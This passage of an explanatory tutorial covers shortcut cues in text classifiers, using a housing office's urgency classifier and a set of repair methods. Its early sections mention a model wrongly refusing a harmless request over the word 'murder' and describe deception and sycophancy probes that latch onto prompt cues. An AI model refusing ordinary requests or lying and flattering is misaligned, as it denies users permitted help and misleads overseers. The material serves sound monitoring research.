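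*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives more specific evidence by comparing harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attempts to hijack a model's instructions. The false-alarm rate of the filter Granite rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, and that of Qwen3Guard rose from zero to 3.5%. Qwen3Guard's increase amounts to only four prompts, and prompts with more of these words may differ in other ways.

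Rewording the same request comes closer to a substitution test. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but a detector reading the model's activations at the end of the request flagged it. Gemma 3 12B refused because of the word "murder", and the detector flagged the request only when it read the activations at a later point, so it was repeating the model's mistake.

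### Probes that learn how their examples were made

Researchers training a probe for deception often produce the deceptive examples by instructing a model to lie and the honest examples by instructing it to tell the truth. The instruction then predicts the label perfectly, so the probe may detect the instruction or its effects instead of the deception.

The same can happen with sycophancy. If every flattering reply in the training data answers a user who asked for reassurance, a probe can score well by detecting requests for reassurance, and then miss flattery of other users. Lying and flattery were also among the weakest features in the August 2026 experiment described earlier, which makes a probe more likely to rely on some other difference between the examples.

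von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. In the first test, false answers came from the character and true ones from the ordinary assistant, so the prompt alone gave the label away. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt.

A third test used questions where a true answer could disobey the instructions and a false answer could follow them. For example, one question asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and its two answers were "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is false but in the right format. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. Values near zero mean that the probe ranked the false answers as more truthful.

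| Training examples for the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" after an answer given under such orders | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

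The second and third probes did well only when the prompt revealed the label. The fourth was trained on honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts, which removed that cue. But the honest replies repeated what the prompt said and the dishonest ones contradicted it, so truth was still correlated with following the prompt, and the probe failed the obedience test almost completely.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They chose its training examples to break the link with obedience, so its score of 0.976 with role-playing characters is better evidence than its perfect score on obedience. Probes may also rely on other cues. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two other conflict sets, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

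A probe's performance depends more on the wording of the system prompt used to produce its examples than on other choices in building it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes 2,000 deception probes trained with different settings. The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, the layer the probe read explained 2.7%, and the dataset explained 2.5%.

*Position* (2026) reports that some earlier deception probes also flag sarcasm, an actor reciting a deceptive line, and a translation of such a line. Whether this is an error depends on the probe's purpose. A sarcastic remark is often literally false, so a probe for false statements could correctly flag it, but a probe for attempts to deceive should not.

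### What each test needs

Substitution tests and conflict sets carry over to all these classifiers, because they need only the classifier's outputs. For a reward model, the tester compares scores instead of labels. Other tests need more access:

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Outputs |
| Conflict set | Outputs and correct labels |
| Hiding random words, as LIME does | Outputs from many runs |
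| Moving a cue between examples in the prompt | Control of the prompt |
| Gradients and switching off attention heads | The model's weights |
| Word counts and partial-input baselines | The training data |
| Retraining without the cue | The training data and the means to train |

People who use a language model through a company's service usually don't have its weights or pretraining data, but they can still count words in the prompt's examples. Tang and colleagues also masked each word in those examples in turn and measured the change in performance, which gave the planted word a high score. A team that builds a probe has the model's activations and its own training examples, so it can run every test in the table. A simple first step is to train a classifier on the instructions without the model's replies. If that classifier predicts the label, the team needs new examples before it can tell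 what the probe has learned.

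## Reducing the dependence

If a classifier relies on a cue because the cue predicts its training labels, the most direct fix is to collect data in which the cue doesn't predict them. The housing office could ask every branch for all the letters it received in the same weeks, urgent or not, and retrain the classifier on those. Each place name, letterhead and local phrase would then appear with both labels in roughly the proportions expected in use. This also breaks links that nobody has noticed, so the office doesn't have to identify the cues in advance, but it must know how the original collection went wrong, and someone has to label the new letters.

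### Bringing the city to 50%

If collecting everything again costs too much, the office can balance the one cue it knows about. There are three ways to get an even split among the letters that mention Leeds:

| Change | Urgent | Not urgent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 80 | |
| Add 240 non-urgent Leeds letters | 320 | 320 | Finding and labelling 240 letters |
| Drop 240 urgent Leeds letters | 80 | 80 | Losing three quarters of the urgent Leeds letters |
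| Count each non-urgent Leeds letter four times | 320 | 320 | The classifier may memorise the same 80 letters |

The exact target is the share of urgent letters among those that don't mention Leeds, which is 48.75%. Matching it would take 256 added letters instead of 240, a difference too small to matter.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured the effect of balancing the training data, using artificial pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background was the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and 91.9% when it matched in 50%.

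Text gives a classifier more cues to use in place of the one such a repair removes. Suppose the Leeds branch stamps its letters with a reference beginning "LS/", and 1,000 of the training letters have the stamp, 850 of them urgent. If 200 of the 240 dropped letters had it, 650 of the remaining 800 stamped letters would be urgent, or 81%. Adding letters works better. If all 240 new letters had the stamp, the urgent share would fall to 850 in 1,240, or 69%. The stamp would still be a strong cue, and it would help the classifier more once the city name no longer did.

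Balancing the stamp would take 700 more non-urgent letters from the Leeds branch, whether or not they mention the city, so it is better to balance by source than by word. The new letters should also cover a range of subjects and dates. If they were all parking queries from 2026, the classifier could learn that "Leeds" together with "2026" means not urgent.

### Replacing names and numbers with type tags

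The office can also hide the cue by replacing every city with the tag CITY and every number with NUMBER, both in the training data and in letters that arrive later. To do this, it only needs to know which type of word misleads the classifier, not the specific names.

In *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) tested replacing names with tags on two datasets, FEVER and the Fake News Challenge (FNC), in which a model compares a claim with evidence. They had noticed that 31 of 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label. Simple tags hide whether the claim and the evidence name the same person or company, so one version numbered the tags, using the same number each time a name was repeated. Another version also replaced many ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad classes such as "motion" or "artifact".

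| Text given to the model | Trained and tested on FEVER | Trained on FEVER, tested on FNC | Trained on FNC, tested on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 48.9% | about 41% |
| Names and numbers deleted | 75.3% | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| Simple type tags | 76.2% | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Numbered type tags | 82.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Numbered tags and word classes | 75.3% | 46.7% | 51.8% |

The largest gain, over 10 points when the model was trained on FNC and tested on FEVER, came from masking much more than names and numbers. Numbered tags alone gained about 5 points in each direction. Simple tags and deletion did worse than the original text, although the paper says that all its masking methods improved transfer. The word classes lowered the score on FNC itself from 65.9% to 45.5%.

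The office classifies each letter on its own, with no second text to compare it to, so it has less need for numbered tags. But if urgent letters name cities more often than other letters do, the tag CITY will replace "Leeds" as a cue.

In *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning*, Seeberger and Riedhammer (2022) used tags to improve a classifier's performance on new disasters. The classifier sorted tweets by the information they contained, such as a request for rescue. They trained it on 51 events and tested it on 21 others. Besides inserting tags, they gave BERT extra training in predicting hidden words in the tweets, hiding tags more often than other words. The table shows F1 averaged over six rare types of tweet that call for action. The familiar events are those in the training data.

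| Version | Familiar events | New events |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.513 | 0.236 |
| Extra practice, no tags | 0.546 | 0.229 |
| Tags, no extra practice | not reported | 0.242 |
| Tags and extra practice | 0.444 | 0.306 |
| The same, also trained on broader categories | not reported | 0.335 |

The full method gained 10 points on new events, but inserting tags without the extra training gained less than one point. On familiar events, tags with extra training scored 7 points lower than ordinary BERT. We would expect this if names, such as those of the town or the storm, had helped the classifier recognise events from its training data.

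### What the tags remove, and what the tagger misses

Tags also remove useful information. "No heating for 20 days" and "no heating for 2 days" become the same sentence. The office could leave durations and temperatures alone and mask only house numbers, reference numbers and years, or it could replace durations with ranges such as "over a week". Place names can matter too. If six tenants of one tower block report a smell of gas, the block's name connects their letters.

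The tagger that finds the names will make mistakes. Suppose it misses "Leeds" in a random tenth of the 400 letters. The name then remains in 40 letters, 32 of them urgent, so in the simple word-adding classifier it would still add ln 4 to the log-odds of any later letter in which the tagger misses it. If the tagger misses more names in hurried, badly spelled letters, and those are more often urgent, its errors also become a cue for urgency. Searching the letters for known town names as well will catch most of the names it misses.

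A tagger can also make the opposite error and remove ordinary words. Bath is an English city, so "Bath overflowing again" could become "CITY overflowing again". In an example from Suntwal and colleagues, the tagger recognised "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the two no longer matched. Seeberger and Riedhammer used a tagger with an F1 of only 0.69 on 300 tweets they had annotated by hand, but the method still helped on new events.

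Inserting names is an alternative to removing them. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) describes adding generated reviews that mention a location and keep the original label. A simple sentiment classifier's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.0% on Yelp and from 90.1% to 91.2% on IMDB, but these gains don't show whether it relied less on locations. If the office inserted "Leeds" into copies of 1,000 urgent and 1,000 non-urgent letters, 55% of the letters with the name (1,320 of 2,400) would be urgent. This takes almost no effort, but the office has to know the cue beforehand.

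### Editing letters until the label changes

Another approach, called counterfactual data augmentation, keeps the cue and changes the label. Someone edits an urgent Leeds letter just enough to make it non-urgent, and the office trains the classifier on both versions. If the office does this for all 400 Leeds letters, making urgent ones non-urgent and non-urgent ones urgent, the name appears in 400 letters with each label. Any other word the editors leave alone also appears equally often under both labels, so nobody has to identify the cue beforehand.

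For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and NLI examples in this way. The whole project cost $10,778. A review took about five minutes to edit; at that speed, 400 letters would take about 33 hours. The table shows the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM) and BERT on film reviews.

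| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and their edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

Collecting over five times as many ordinary reviews improved results on the edited test set much less than adding 1,700 edited reviews did. That comparison favours the edits because the test reviews came from the same editing process, so results on other kinds of text are better evidence. With equal amounts of training data, BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews when trained with edits and 80.0% without them. The edits also raised its scores by about 4 points on both tweets and Yelp reviews.

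The edits broke the link between sentiment and words such as "romantic" and "horror", which the workers had no reason to change. But they did change ratings, for example from "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", so this data would not teach a classifier to ignore ratings. The workers also had their own editing habits, and BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

The results for NLI were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 of Kaushik and colleagues' original and edited examples. It did no better on MNLI than a model trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, possibly because the edited copies repeat most of the original wording. The edited set had about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

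On one test, the model trained on the edited examples scored lower than one trained only on the 1,700 examples that the workers had started from. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspect that the workers' edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

Later methods try to produce more varied edits with less work. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that generating many edits from a small number of human ones improved robustness about as much as a fully human-edited set. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that looser rewrites by a language model were more useful for sentiment classification than minimal edits. Because the results are mixed, the office could first edit perhaps 100 letters and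 compare them with 100 newly labelled ones, which may take no longer to produce.

### Training on the worst group

The remaining methods leave the letters as they are and change how the classifier learns from them. Most begin by dividing the examples into groups by label and cue, as for worst-group accuracy. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the group the model currently handles worst:

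L(θ) = max over groups g of (1 / n_g) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on one example, and the sum covers the n_g examples in group g. The invented losses below show how this formula changes which classifier training selects.

| Group | Share of letters | Loss, classifier A | Loss, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, urgent | 3.2% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Leeds, not urgent | 0.8% | 1.50 | 0.70 |
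| No Leeds, urgent | 46.8% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| No Leeds, not urgent | 49.2% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Average over all letters | | 0.303 | 0.326 |
| Worst group | | 1.50 | 0.70 |

Ordinary training selects A, which relies on the city name, while group DRO selects B. Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and multiplies the group's updates by it. This adds less than 5% to the running time of each pass through the data.

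Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the method needs a further restriction. A large model can memorise every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves no worst group to improve. On MNLI, with groups defined by label and the presence of a negation word, BERT trained this way reached a worst-group accuracy of only 66.4%. Stopping training after a few passes through the data raised it to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training stopped early. Giving every group equal weight throughout training did not help, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%.

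Group DRO requires knowing the cue and marking which training examples contain it. This is easy for "Leeds", which a program can search for, but slow for a cue such as tone.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed *Just Train Twice* (JTT), which avoids marking the training data. JTT first trains a classifier briefly, so that the classifier learns the easy cues but can't memorise the exceptions. It then takes the training examples this classifier gets wrong, counts each several times, and trains a second classifier from scratch.

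Suppose the first classifier marks every Leeds letter urgent and gets 8% of the other letters wrong. Its errors are the 80 non-urgent Leeds letters and 768 letters from elsewhere. Counting each error four times gives 320 non-urgent Leeds letters against 320 urgent ones. This is the same balance as before, but no one had to name the city. Counting each error ten times would give 800 against 320, and "Leeds" would become a cue for non-urgent letters.

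The multiplier and the length of the first training run therefore both matter. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on validation examples marked for the cue. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. So users of the method must still know the cue, though they need to mark it in far fewer examples. The method also gives extra weight to any letter with a wrong label, because a good classifier will disagree with that label.

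### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on a cue may still have learned the genuine features. In the bird experiment, the model trained with 95% matching backgrounds reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The model could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Deep feature reweighting, the repair from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer. The office would run its classifier on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each of the four groups, save the activations that feed the last layer, and fit a logistic regression to them. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted ten such regressions on different balanced samples and averaged their weights. This takes minutes and has one setting to tune, but the office must know the cue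 and mark which held-out examples contain it.

The table gives worst-group and average accuracy for BERT. The cue is negation on MNLI and mentions of identity groups on CivilComments.

| Method | Where the cue must be marked | MNLI, worst / average | CivilComments, worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 65.9% / 82.8% | 55.6% / 92.1% |
| Equal-sized groups, the rest dropped | Training and validation | 68.9% / not reported | not reported |
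| JTT | Validation | 72.6% / 78.6% | 69.3% / 91.1% |
| Last layer only | Validation | 74.7% / 82.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 77.7% / 81.4% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

Group DRO did best on MNLI, while the last three methods were about equal on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well on CivilComments as group DRO, so those results are weak evidence that the more elaborate methods are needed. If nobody has marked the cue, a program may be able to mark it, as with the patterns Ravuru and Srivastava found automatically.

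Recent comparisons mostly use images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO generally corrected more than last-layer retraining but needed more computation. Group DRO can adjust the whole network and learns from all the training data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that last-layer retraining works poorly when there are several cues, because the groups become too small. With two labels and five cues that are each present or absent, there are 64 groups, and some may contain no letters.

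For a known cue like "Leeds", the office could start by retraining only the last layer, which takes little compute and needs few marked letters. If the classifier still gets conflicting letters wrong, group DRO is the next step.

### Using sources where the cue varies

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not require the cue to be marked, but it needs training data from at least two sources in which the cue's strength differs. If 90% of Leeds letters were urgent in one year and 70% in the next, no single weight for "Leeds" would be right for both years. IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each source. The penalty is the squared slope of the loss as all the model's scores are scaled slightly up or down, multiplied by a chosen strength λ. A model that relies only on stable cues can make the slope zero in every source.

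*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on film reviews with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's name inserted, as in the experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues. The name matched the sentiment in every review from one training source and in 85% of reviews from the other.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
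| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would choose ordinary training, even though the resulting model relied far more on the names. IRM also lost about 4 points on reviews without an inserted name. With λ at 10, combined accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

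The test used a frozen language model and trained only a linear layer on top, so IRM may behave differently in full fine-tuning. It didn't include group DRO or JTT. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite earlier NLI work in which treating MNLI's genres as sources helped little. IRM helped more when researchers built the sources to differ in a known cue. If the link between Leeds and urgency is equally strong in every source, IRM can't detect that it is spurious.

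### Checks after the repair

A repaired classifier is a new classifier, so the office has to test it again:

1. Repeat the word search and the names-and-numbers baseline on the changed training data, counting tags such as CITY as words. This can reveal a cue that the repair introduced.
2. Repeat the swap from Leeds to Bradford and its control on the same letters, and look at the direction of the change. If swapping out "Leeds" now makes letters more urgent, the repair has gone too far. Report urgent and non-urgent letters separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.
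3. Swap the cues that could have taken over, such as the "LS/" stamp and the postcode, separately and together.
4. Measure errors on conflicting letters that played no part in the repair. The marked letters used to retrain the last layer or tune JTT don't qualify.
5. Measure accuracy on ordinary letters and on a branch absent from training, to see what the repair cost and whether it helps beyond the cue it targeted.
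6. Train several versions with different random seeds, before and after the repair, to check that the improvement is larger than the usual variation between runs.

*BiasFlow* (2026) warns that high worst-group accuracy does not prove that the network beneath the last layer ignores the cue. Last-layer retraining leaves that part of the network unchanged, so its activations still carry whatever information they had about the city. If the office later fits a new last layer to the same network, perhaps to sort letters by department, it will need to balance and test the letters for that task too.
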